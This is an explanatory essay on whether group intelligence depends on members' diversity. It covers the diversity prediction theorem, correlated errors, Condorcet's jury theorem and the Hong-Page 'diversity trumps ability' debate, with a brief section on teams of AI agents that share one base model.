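# Whether collective intelligence depends on diversity of values, passions and experience, among people and among AI agents

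## The claim and the different things it means by diversity

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to make judgements or solve problems, such as forecasting an election or designing an engine. Political theorists, economists and management researchers have studied it in parliaments, markets and firms, and computer scientists now study it in teams of AI systems. A common view in all these fields is that groups owe much of their intelligence to differences among their members.

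In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill already held that people can approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing what "persons of every variety of opinion" say about it. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) quote him to support their claim that cognitive diversity is "essential to creativity and collective intelligence". Some advocates also include values. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Epistemic Benefits of Diversity*, Bohman (2006) names "opinions, values, and perspectives" as three aspects of the diversity that helps a democracy reason well.

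Other defenders of diversity reject that list. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, objects that such loose appeals fail to identify what improves a group's performance. She thinks the benefit comes mainly from differences in how people see the world, interpret its problems and make predictions. Differences of value and opinion probably accompany these, but she does not think they are the main cause. The dispute is easy to miss because the word "diversity" covers so much. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Human Diversity*, a list by an advocacy group, includes moods and habits along with interests, values and experience.

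### What it means for a group to be more intelligent

A group can outperform its average member, outperform its best member, or outperform other groups across many kinds of task. Evidence for one of these may be poor evidence for the others.

A group can easily beat its average member, at least in forecasting. If the group uses the mean of its members' forecasts, and error is the squared distance from the truth, the group's error is never larger than the average of its members' errors, and it is smaller whenever their forecasts differ. The social scientist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives an example from American football, in which seven forecasters predicted when teams would pick each of the top dozen players in the 2005 draft. The forecasters' total squared errors averaged 137.3, and the best forecaster's was 75. The error of the group's combined forecast was 34.4, so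 the group also beat its best member. Page warns that this happens only some of the time.

Whether to compare a group with its average member or its best member depends on what the organiser knows. A committee that only beats the average doctor is of little use to a hospital that can already identify its best diagnostician, but it is more useful to one that cannot tell its doctors apart and would otherwise have to pick one at random.

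In a talk reported by the CFA Institute, the psychologist Anita Woolley asked whether some teams consistently do well in many different situations, as people with high general intelligence do. This is a comparison between groups, so a group could rank high among them and still do worse than its own best member.

### Experience, ways of thinking, values and passions

A hospital committee of five people might be asked to shorten waits in the emergency department. If the five were exactly alike, they would know the same facts, picture the department in the same way, try the same remedies, want the same results and enjoy the same parts of the job. We could then change one of these things at a time.

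Diversity of experience means that members have seen, learned or heard different things, and so hold different information. One member has worked nights and knows that blood results come back slowly after ten o'clock. Another runs a ward and knows that beds stay full until the afternoon because patients can't leave until a consultant signs their discharge papers. Once they tell each other these facts, that difference between them is gone.

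Cognitive diversity, which consists of differences in perspectives and heuristics, can survive such an exchange. Page defines a perspective as a way of representing the set of possible solutions. It determines which solutions lie next to each other. In Page's example, a cook with a bland soup reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If the spices had been arranged by colour, the cook might have found cinnamon. On the committee, two members have the same records, but one pictures the department as a floor plan and looks for rooms to bring closer together, while the other pictures it as a timetable and looks for hours with too few staff.

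Heuristics are rules for finding solutions. Page describes two engineers who want to speed up an assembly line. One breaks tasks into smaller ones, and the other changes their order. In the hospital, breaking up tasks might mean dividing the nurse's assessment into a quick check and a full one. Changing the order might mean taking blood before the doctor sees the patient instead of afterwards.

Values are what a member wants for its own sake, and they determine how that member ranks outcomes. One member of the committee wants the lowest average wait. Another would accept a longer average wait if the sickest patients reached a doctor sooner. These two could agree on every fact and forecast and still choose different plans.

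A member's passions are the kinds of work that attract them, and how strongly. Even if all five committee members accept a single measure of success, one may happily spend evenings redrawing the staff rota while another keeps tinkering with the appointment software. The committee then works on more of the problem than it would if everyone wanted to redraw the rota.

People often mistake a disagreement about means for a disagreement about values. Economists call the things a person wants as ends in themselves fundamental preferences, and preferences among ways of getting them instrumental preferences. Suppose two members of the committee disagree about whether to open a second assessment desk. If both want the lowest average wait but disagree about whether the desk would reduce it, only their instrumental preferences differ, and a month's trial could settle the matter. If one cares most about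 the sickest patients and the other about the average wait, they could still disagree about the desk even if the trial turned out exactly as both expected.

Some definitions of value blur this distinction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which people consistently judge some options better than others. Its example criteria for a purchase include price and reliability as well as beauty. Most people want a low price because it leaves them money for other things, so a group could be diverse in Heylighen's sense even if all its members ultimately wanted the same thing.

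The opposite mistake is also possible, because people can describe their goals in the same words but want different outcomes. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, describe traders who all aim to maximise their own profit. Each means a different person's profit, so their rankings of outcomes conflict. The same is true of five department heads who each want the largest budget for their own department.

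Even "more diverse" has no single meaning. Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, divide diversity within organisations into separation, variety and disparity, and illustrate them with three teams of eight who study how patients experience hospital treatment:

| Type | What differs | The team in the example | When it is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Position on one scale, such as an attitude or value | Half revere interpretive research and half disparage it | Two equal camps stand at opposite ends |
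| Variety | Kind of knowledge or experience | Eight members from eight backgrounds, among them a psychologist, a linguist and a physician | Every member belongs to a different category |
| Disparity | Status, pay or other assets | One renowned professor and seven beginners | One member stands far above the rest |

The theories that Harrison and Klein review predict that separation leads to conflict, variety to better decisions, and disparity to competition and silence. A study that treats all three as one quantity may therefore find no overall effect, because the benefits of variety can cancel out the harms of separation and disparity.

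In real groups, the kinds of difference tend to occur together. Page traces perspectives and heuristics to training, practice and life experience, and adds that values, identities and cultures influence how people see the world. A hospital committee with mixed values may therefore do well because its members' values led them to learn different things. In that case the benefit comes from their knowledge, and the hospital could have looked for that knowledge directly. The same caution applies to race, gender and age, which Page treats as distinct from cognitive differences though often correlated with them.

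### The argument in four premises

The case for diversity rests on four premises:

1. Members who differ notice different things or try different things.
2. Some of what they notice or try bears on the task.
3. The group can recognise the good contributions and combine them.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the disagreement that comes with the difference.

Differences between team members are often irrelevant to the task. In Page's example of a team that wants to improve a car's fuel efficiency, someone who thinks about the weight of the parts will probably have useful ideas, but someone who thinks about their colour probably will not.

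Recognising a good contribution can be harder than producing one. Page says that organisations need some method of picking out the useful perspectives. Landemore assumes such a method in her model of deliberation, where an "oracle", which may be a person, a machine or an intuition, reveals the value of any proposal accurately and easily. The hospital committee has no oracle, and might need months to test a new rota fairly. As Heterodox Academy points out, a team that shares information badly can also leave important facts unsaid.

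Page expects large gains from combining contributions. The committee can divide the nurse's assessment, take blood earlier, or do both, so two remedies give it three plans to consider. Three remedies give seven plans, and *n* remedies give 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, if all of them are compatible. The count includes bad plans as well as good ones, so having more plans helps only a group that can tell them apart.

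Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder. A Stanford Graduate School of Business summary (1999) of research by Margaret Neale and two co-authors describes diversity of goals and values as potentially the most damaging of the types they studied. Such differences also weaken the premise about recognition, because members with different fundamental preferences may not agree on which contributions are good. The night worker's facts about blood results don't raise this problem, so the argument can succeed for diversity of experience even if it fails for diversity of values.

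### Helping and being necessary

Landemore notes that many theorists have called diversity "useful, even necessary" for good deliberation. These are different claims. Diversity is useful if adding it to a group, with everything else equal, improves the result. It is necessary, meaning that collective intelligence depends on it, only if no group without it could do as well. If identical members can get the same benefit by other means, diversity can still be useful, but it isn't necessary.

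A group can beat its best member through repetition alone, with no lasting difference among its members. Suppose three identical doctors each have an independent 50% chance of spotting the fault in a rota. The probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%, so the group does better than any one doctor, provided that the others recognise the answer when they hear it. Landemore concedes something close to this, that a group of people who think exactly alike may find the best solution more often than any one of them, though not with certainty. Repetition does not help if the doctors share a blind spot that gives each of them no chance of seeing the fault.

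A single person can also use several methods. Page writes that "Crowds are not wise, but crowds of models are." In his example, different people estimate how much leather a cow will yield by treating the cow as a sphere, a box or an ellipsoid, and their answers are averaged. One person could work through all three models.

Assigning people different tasks can also substitute for recruiting different kinds of people. Five identical doctors could each spend a week on a different ward and come back with different information, which would give the committee diversity of experience. Likewise, a member with no passion for rotas might be told to redraw the rota, and a member could argue for a value that he or she does not hold. These substitutes may work less well, because a reluctant worker may give up early and an advocate without conviction may overlook the best arguments. Experiments are needed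 to measure how much is lost, and the loss may differ between values, passions and experience.

### AI agents, base models and personas

A hospital could easily set up five identical AI agents, though it could never find five identical doctors. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, for instance by searching files, writing code and sending messages to other agents. The agents discussed here run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text across a large body of writing and are then usually trained further on human judgements of their answers. An agent's base model is the trained network it runs on. A persona is a character, role or set of values that a developer gives an agent in written instructions. It can change how the agent behaves, but it doesn't change the base model.

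Copying a base model costs very little compared with training one, so thousands of agents can share one set of values and one training history. Whether such systems have values in the full sense is disputed. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from text but have no drives of their own, and that their goals come from users' requests. But a group's performance depends on how its agents rank the options when they have to choose, and copies with the same instructions will tend to rank them alike. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) looks at systems whose agents represent different cultures. It reports that when all the agents run on a single model, their values are less diverse than those of the human comparison group, and become more alike as the number of agents rises.

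A developer can try to restore differences among agents one at a time, by giving them different files, search methods, tasks or goals, which is rarely possible with human groups. But instructions may produce only a crude version of the difference. Sourati and colleagues describe a model that had to give a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration. Its response began with a remark about possibly being unable to observe the US-Mexican border visually, which is an outsider's stereotype of how such a person thinks.

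Agents can also have different roles without having different values. Lee and colleagues describe a software team in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and another reviews the result, all serving one goal. They would not call this team a society, because they reserve that word for populations whose agents can pursue their own objectives even against the system's interests. They also cite an experiment by Takata and co-workers in which initially identical agents developed distinct roles as they interacted, which they count as a weaker form of individuality. Copies of a model can therefore come to behave differently as their histories diverge, but they still share any blind spots in the base model.

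## Different experience: why pooled judgements can beat individual ones

A hospital committee is estimating how many patients will come to the emergency department next Monday. One member remembers last winter's Mondays, another has heard that a nearby clinic is closing, and a third has read the latest flu figures. Each writes down a guess, and the committee averages the guesses. Because the members have different information, they will tend to be wrong in different ways, and some of their errors will cancel out.

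### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose that 100 patients came and the guesses were 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, so the committee's squared error is 5<sup>2</sup>, or 25. The members' squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses lie 25, 5 and 20 away from 105, and the squares of those distances average 350, which is the variance of the guesses. The committee's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus this variance, or 375 − 350 = 25.

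The sum comes out this way for any guesses and any true value. Page calls the result the diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their guesses. To prove it, write *θ* for the true value, *s<sub>i</sub>* for the guess of member *i* and *c* for the average guess. Each member's error then splits into two parts:

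*s<sub>i</sub>* − *θ* = (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + (*c* − *θ*)<sup>2</sup> + 2(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *c*)(*c* − *θ*). When we average this over all the members, the last term disappears, because *c* is the average of the guesses and so the distances *s<sub>i</sub>* − *c* add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus (*c* − *θ*)<sup>2</sup>, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

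In Page's football example, the variance of the forecasts was 102.9, which equals the gap between the forecasters' average squared error and the group's squared error. A more extreme case is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the scientist Francis Galton came across at a cattle fair in 1906. In Page's figures for that contest, the average squared error was 2,956.0 and the variance was 2,955.4, so the group's squared error was only 0.6. A typical visitor was wrong by about 54 pounds, while the average of all the guesses was wrong by less than one pound.

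The theorem is an algebraic identity that holds even for random numbers, so its fit to a set of forecasts is no evidence that diverse groups are wise. It also doesn't imply that a group should recruit whoever disagrees most. If a fourth member joins the committee and guesses 180, the variance rises from 350 to 1,317, but the average squared error rises from 375 to 1,881, so the committee's squared error rises from 25 to 564.

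If the fourth member instead guesses 75, the average moves to 97.5 and the committee's squared error falls to about 6, even though this person is no more accurate than the worst of the original three. The newcomer helps by being wrong in the opposite direction from the group. Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual accuracy. The arithmetic supports this, since one unit of variance offsets one unit of average error. In practice, though, a committee can't adjust the two separately, because anyone who changes a guess usually changes both.

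The group also does not need to disagree when it decides. Suppose the three members talk first and all settle on 105. The variance is now zero, so the average squared error equals the committee's error, which is still 25. If they explained their reasons, they might do better and settle on 102. If they deferred to the most confident member, they might all say 125, for an error of 625. Talking can therefore replace averaging if the members' information gets into the discussion, but experiments have found that groups often fail to mention what only one member knows.

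### The same identity in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call this result the ambiguity decomposition. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for ensembles, which are sets of models that produce one joint answer. "Ambiguity" is their word for the variance of the models' outputs. They remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one, and that greater disagreement improves the ensemble if the individual errors don't rise with it.

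Krogh and Vedelsby also found a practical use for disagreement, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. Since the group's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the variance. The hospital committee, with its variance of 350, can tell before Monday that its members' squared errors will average at least 350. Members who agree may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for five networks. At each step they took 800 random inputs and added to the training data the one on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble learned significantly better than it did from random examples.

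Another of their experiments deliberately gave five identical networks different experience by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. This should make the networks disagree more, but it also leaves each with less to learn from. Over 12 runs the two effects roughly cancelled, and the ensemble did about as well as one whose networks had all seen every example. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Dividing a fixed stock of information among a committee's members therefore may not improve its judgement, and the committee has more to gain from a member who brings facts that nobody else had.

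In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) warn against treating the identity as a general law, because the form given here holds only for squared error and plain or weighted averages. They extend it to some other measures of error, each with its own way of combining answers, and conclude that diversity lowers the expected error only if the members' individual quality stays fixed. In one of their tests, on images of handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones, but the larger networks still performed better because each was much better on its own.

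### How much a similar member adds

The theorem describes one set of guesses after the fact. Someone assembling a committee needs to know how much another member is likely to help, which depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

Assume that each member's errors average out to zero over many questions, that they all have the same variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, and that the errors of any two members have correlation *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one member's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err alike. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is made up of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of size *ρσ*<sup>2</sup>. Dividing by *n*<sup>2</sup> gives the expected squared error of the average:

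(*σ*<sup>2</sup> / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Independent members would have achieved *σ*<sup>2</sup> / *n*. The group is therefore worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent members, and this is its effective number of members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to a 1965 work by Kish and applies it to a panel of nine AI judges, which turn out to be worth about two. Ten members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at that correlation no number of members is worth more than two.

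| Correlation between errors | 10 members are worth | 100 members are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called these limits "remarkably low". If the errors of a hundred people have a correlation of even 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a real committee, their pooled judgement is only about as precise as that of nine independent people.

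If the errors of ten people have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the group's effective number of independent members is 1.8, and adding ninety more people like them raises it by less than 0.2. Adding instead one person whose errors are unrelated to those of the original ten would raise it to 2.8, if the group gave that person's guess about a third of the total weight. If the group simply averaged all eleven guesses, it would reach only 2.2, because the ten similar members would have too much weight. So a group that recruits for different experience may also have to change how it combines opinions.

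Identical members can also gather separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of several doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. The gain is limited here too, because something in the patient's body might spoil all the tests at once.

Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares, and the formula excludes such errors by assuming that each member's errors average zero. Mind Matters (2020) describes how Jack Treynor asked students to guess the number of beans in a jar. Their average was 871. Treynor then advised them to allow for the air space at the top and the thinness of the plastic, and their new average was 979, which was 15% too high. That implies a true number of about 850, so the original average was only about 2% too high. The advice had pushed everyone's guesses in the same direction.

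A much larger survey also suggests that people share some of their errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a question that asked readers to estimate a distance of 2,486 km. The typical error of nearly 7,000 individual readers was 918 km, which fell to 714 km when their answers were combined in pairs. If the guesses had been independent and centred on the truth, pairing should have reduced the error to roughly 650 km. The comparison is loose because some answers were wildly wrong.

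### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many groups vote instead of averaging. The classic result about them is by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. A group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet's theorem has two conditions:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
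- **Independence:** whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and about 98% in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and the majority in a group of 101 is nearly always wrong.

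A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not guarantee that their judgements are independent. They may still have read the same reports, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such common causes usually make voters right or wrong together.

Suppose that in four cases out of five the evidence before a jury is sound, and each juror is then right 70% of the time. In the fifth case the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Overall a juror is right 62% of the time, which satisfies the competence condition, so if the jurors' judgements were independent, a huge jury would almost always be right. But the jurors share the same evidence, so a huge jury is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, which makes it right about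 80% of the time. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a general version of this result. Adding jurors brings the group closer to the limit set by its evidence, but only better or additional evidence can raise that limit. This is the clearest argument for including people with different experience rather than just more people.

When members differ in ability, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best member alone. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. A group that knows how able its members are can give the abler ones more weight. Diversity of experience doesn't have to bring unequal ability with it, since people can be equally reliable for different reasons.

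Voting also lacks the guarantee that averaging gives. Three voters who split two to one disagree by the same amount whichever side is right, but the vote removes one member's error if the majority is right and discards the only correct answer if it is wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong answers, any measure of diversity must depend on what the correct answer is, and that diversity can make a majority vote less accurate.

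For the same reason, the effective number of members does not reliably predict how often a majority will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) use it in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* to measure how much independent information a panel provides, but caution that the pattern of shared errors also matters. When the errors are concentrated in a few members with a common weakness, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

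### When there are more than two answers

When a question has only two options, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. With more options, the wrong votes may be split, so the correct answer can win with less than half the vote. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to votes in which the option with the most support wins. In their version, each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any single wrong one, even if the chance of choosing correctly is below one half.

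In a hypothetical vote, 100 hospital staff choose which of four faults is causing the delays, and each has a 40% chance of choosing the right one. If the other 60% is spread evenly over the three wrong answers, the right answer will get about 40 votes and each wrong one about 20, so the group will almost certainly be right. If all the mistaken staff choose the same wrong answer, it will get about 60 votes and the right one about 40, so the group will very probably be wrong. The staff are equally accurate in both cases, and their answers, scored only as right or wrong, are uncorrelated, so the effective number of members is 100 both times.

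Members of a group will have correlated errors if they all tend to miss the same hard questions, but this may not harm the group's judgement. If 70 out of 100 people miss a question but split roughly evenly among seven wrong answers, each of those gets about ten votes and the correct answer wins with 30. The group fails when its members share a reason for making one particular mistake, such as an outdated manual that everybody has read. An organiser who wants to know whether a group's members are different enough can therefore learn more by comparing their wrong answers than by counting how often they are wrong together.

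### Where values come in

These results depend on the members' guesses or votes, the truth, and how the errors are related, with no term for what the members want. Values can still affect the guesses, votes and errors indirectly, because people look into what they care about.

On the hospital committee, the member who worries most about the sickest patients may have studied the ambulance records, while the member who wants the lowest average wait may have studied the records of minor injuries. If the members of a second committee all shared the same values, but divided up the records in the same way and made the same guesses, their average guess would have the same error.

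A defender of mixed values could reply that the second committee has to know which records to look at. People who care about a matter sometimes find evidence that nobody else would have thought to request, which is a good practical reason to include them. But a member who has the usual values and a passion for ambulances might find the same evidence.

Differences in values can also make a pooled estimate less accurate, because members who want different outcomes have a motive to misreport what they think. Suppose the member who guessed 125 wants more staff and says 180 to get them. The committee's average rises from 105 to 123, and its squared error rises from 25 to 544. Another member might offset this by deliberately reporting too low a number, but the committee can't rely on that.

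A shared objective removes this motive, but people may still vote insincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror, one of nine, who believes the defendant is guilty and wants only a correct verdict. Her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so perhaps she should vote for innocence too. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all thought guilty. The reasoning can't work for everyone because it depends on the others voting sincerely. Discussion before the vote reduces the danger.

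Values do count as evidence when the question is about the members' own interests. Suppose a town votes on which of two sites for a clinic would suit most residents. If each person votes for the site they think is better for them, the majority can choose the right one even though nobody was trying to work out what would suit most residents. A small panel of residents who all wanted the same thing might unanimously choose the wrong site, unless they asked everyone else.

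## Different ways of searching for a solution: the Hong-Page theorem and its critics

Averaging and voting combine answers that the members of a group already have. A hospital committee designing a better staff rota may have no good answer yet, so its members must search for one by improving on each other's attempts. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known argument that differences help with this kind of work. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%, and must choose between the 20 highest scorers and 20 people picked at random. They argue that under certain conditions the random 20 will do better, which they call "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they mean cognitive diversity, or differences in people's perspectives and heuristics.

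### A search around a ring

In Hong and Page's main simulation, the possible solutions are points on a ring, and each point has a value. An agent here is a simple search rule, not an AI system, and consists of a short list of step sizes. It looks ahead clockwise by the first step size and moves there if that point has a higher value. It then tries the next step size, returning to the start of the list after the last one, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

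An agent's step sizes are its heuristic. All the agents have the same perspective, because they arrange the solutions in the same order. Hong and Page report similar results from simulations in which the perspectives varied instead. They expect that people with different perspectives would in practice have trouble understanding each other's solutions, so they suggest firms might hire people who share a perspective but use different heuristics.

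Suppose the hospital committee has twelve possible rotas, arranged like the hours on a clock:

| Rota | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 20 | 95 | 50 | 45 | 70 | 65 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 80 |

Anna's step sizes are 1 and 3, and Ben's are 4 and 5. Anna begins at rota 1, which is worth 30. One step ahead is rota 2, worth only 20, so she stays. Three steps ahead is rota 4, worth 50, so she moves there. She then rejects rota 5 and moves to rota 7, worth 65. Rotas 8 and 10 are worse, so she is stuck.

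Ben takes over at rota 7. He rejects rota 11, four steps ahead, but moves to rota 12, five steps ahead, which is worth 80. His steps from there lead only to rotas 4 and 5, which are worse. Anna tries again and finds rota 3, three steps ahead and worth 95. Neither can improve on it, and it is the best of the twelve.

Working alone from rota 1, Anna would have stopped at a value of 65 and Ben at 45. Two copies of Anna would also have stopped at 65, since the second would have retried the steps that had just failed. A solution that an agent cannot improve is called a local optimum for that agent. The group stops only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member, so a new member helps by having a step that works where everyone else is stuck.

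### The best ten against a random ten

Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 points and gave each point a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three different step sizes between 1 and 12, and their order mattered, so there were 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, possible agents. They scored each agent by the average value it reached from all 2,000 starting points. They then compared a group of the ten highest scorers with a group of ten drawn at random. The members of each group took turns, as Anna and Ben did.

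In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and scored 93.2 as a group. The ten randomly chosen agents averaged 85.6 individually but scored 94.7 as a group. Both groups did far better than the best single agent.

To measure the diversity of two agents, Hong and Page compared their lists position by position and took the share of positions that differed. They then averaged this over all the pairs in a group. These are their averages over 50 runs:

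| Group size and largest step | Score of best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The result is easy to reproduce. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran the simulation on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine. The random group outscored the group of best individual performers on 97.6% of the rings, averaging 94.82 against 92.53.

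But the 1,320 agents in this simulation hardly differ in ability. The best scores only three points higher than the worst, whereas the applicants in Hong and Page's hiring example differ by up to 30. In the simulation, the group's variety more than made up for a small loss of individual ability, but that doesn't show it would make up for a large one.

### The theorem

Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which they offer as an explanation of the simulation. It assumes a finite set of solutions and a population containing several kinds of agent, with these conditions:

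- All agents judge solutions by the same value function, which has a single highest point.
- An agent never ends its search at a worse solution than it started from, and gains nothing by searching again from where it stopped.
- The problem is difficult: every agent fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- The population is diverse: for every solution except the best, at least one kind of agent would move away from it.
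- Exactly one kind of agent has the highest average score.
- A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.
- Every starting point has some chance of coming up, and the chances are the same for all agents.
- Agents enter a group by independent random draws in which every kind has some chance of coming up each time, so the same kind can come up repeatedly.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*, with *N* the larger, such that a group of *N*<sub>1</sub> agents drawn at random outperforms the best *N*<sub>1</sub> agents from a separate random draw of *N*.

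The proof first shows that a large enough random group is almost certain to find the best solution. Let *m* be the chance of drawing the rarest kind of agent. For any solution short of the best, each draw has a chance of at least *m* of producing an agent who can improve on it. The chance that none of *n* draws does so is therefore at most (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

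The rest of the proof shows that the group of the best agents sometimes fails. As *N* grows, the pool eventually contains enough copies of the single best kind of agent to fill all *N*<sub>1</sub> places. These copies get stuck at the same points, so together they do no better than one alone. By assumption, even the best agent fails from some starting points.

The best agents in the simulation were all different, but they still resembled one another. On any ring, a few step sizes work well, and the top agents tend to use them. On one ring in Grim and colleagues' replication, all nine of the best agents used steps of 4 and 12, and the whole group used only five of the twelve step sizes. Nine agents drawn at random would use about eleven on average. A larger pool should make the resemblance stronger, because it contains more agents who use the same few successful methods, and they take more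 of the top places.

The table does not confirm this last point. When Hong and Page raised the largest step from 12 to 20, the pool grew from 1,320 agents to 6,840, but the measured diversity of the best ten rose from 71% to 74%. The larger pool also had more step sizes, so its agents had more ways to differ.

Hong and Page add that the best agents are identical only because they assumed a finite number of solutions, and that in a more general version the agents are similar but not identical. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, replies that the general version has to assume this similarity too.

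### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson made the best-known attack on the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), which first shows that the theorem as printed is false. Suppose there are four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One agent moves from *a* to *d* but gets stuck at *b* and *c*. A second moves from *a* or *b* to *c*, and a third from *a* or *c* to *b*. For every solution except *d*, at least one agent would move away from it, so the theorem's diversity condition holds. But a group that starts at *b* or *c* will go back and forth between them and never find *d*.

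The error is easy to fix by requiring that no two solutions have the same value. Daniel Kuehn, who defends Hong and Page in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), instead proposed a rule for breaking ties. Romaniega points out that such a rule would only choose between *b* and *c*, and the group would still miss *d*. Page replied that he had meant a stronger condition, under which some agents can find a better solution wherever the group is stuck. That condition also fixes the error, and the rest of the dispute does not depend on it.

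Thompson's main objection is that even the corrected theorem is trivial. She imagines six kinds of agent, one for each face of a die. If we roll the die 50 times to form a random group, the group will almost certainly include all six kinds. If we roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 agents, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best kind. Hong and Page's conditions imply that the six kinds together always succeed and that the best kind alone sometimes fails. So the random group does better, but only because it has the other five kinds of agent in addition to the best kind, which is all the other group has.

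An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, and if it could, the copies might divide the work between them. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten humans are unlikely to do. Hong and Page's conditions also rule out any gain from repeated attempts. Three identical doctors checking a rota would get such a gain if each had an independent chance of spotting a fault.

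Kuehn answers that Thompson's criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, and that they show little appreciation of how social scientists use mathematics. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson describes one such use. A coach choosing a relay team should pick the fastest runners, and many people conclude from cases like this that the best team always consists of the best individuals. Hong and Page's results show that this is not true by definition, which is a real but modest point.

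Romaniega takes Thompson's argument further by removing the random draws and the copies. The remaining argument is that the best agent sometimes fails and all the agents together always succeed, so all the agents together do better than the best one. On this account, diversity and ability enter only through the premises, and the probability theory ensures that the two groups have the right members. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on those premises, so the theorem cannot settle the hiring question. The 20 highest scorers among 1,000 applicants are 20 different people, who may well be able to solve the problem between them.

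Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. It doesn't use copies of agents, and it allows agents to undo each other's moves. The more diverse group includes one member who makes a change for the worse at one particular solution. Other members may then reverse the change, and the group can repeat these moves indefinitely. A less diverse group, whose members never make things worse, always reaches the best solution. Romaniega considers these assumptions more realistic than Hong and Page's, but does not claim that the new theorem supports any conclusions about society. It does show how much Hong and Page's result depends on every member being able to recognise an improvement.

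Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, are less critical. They accept the corrected proof and agree that it depends on diversity, but they call the conclusion "a relatively weak existence claim". It shows that suitable group sizes exist, but not whether a particular team of ten should give up some ability for more variety.

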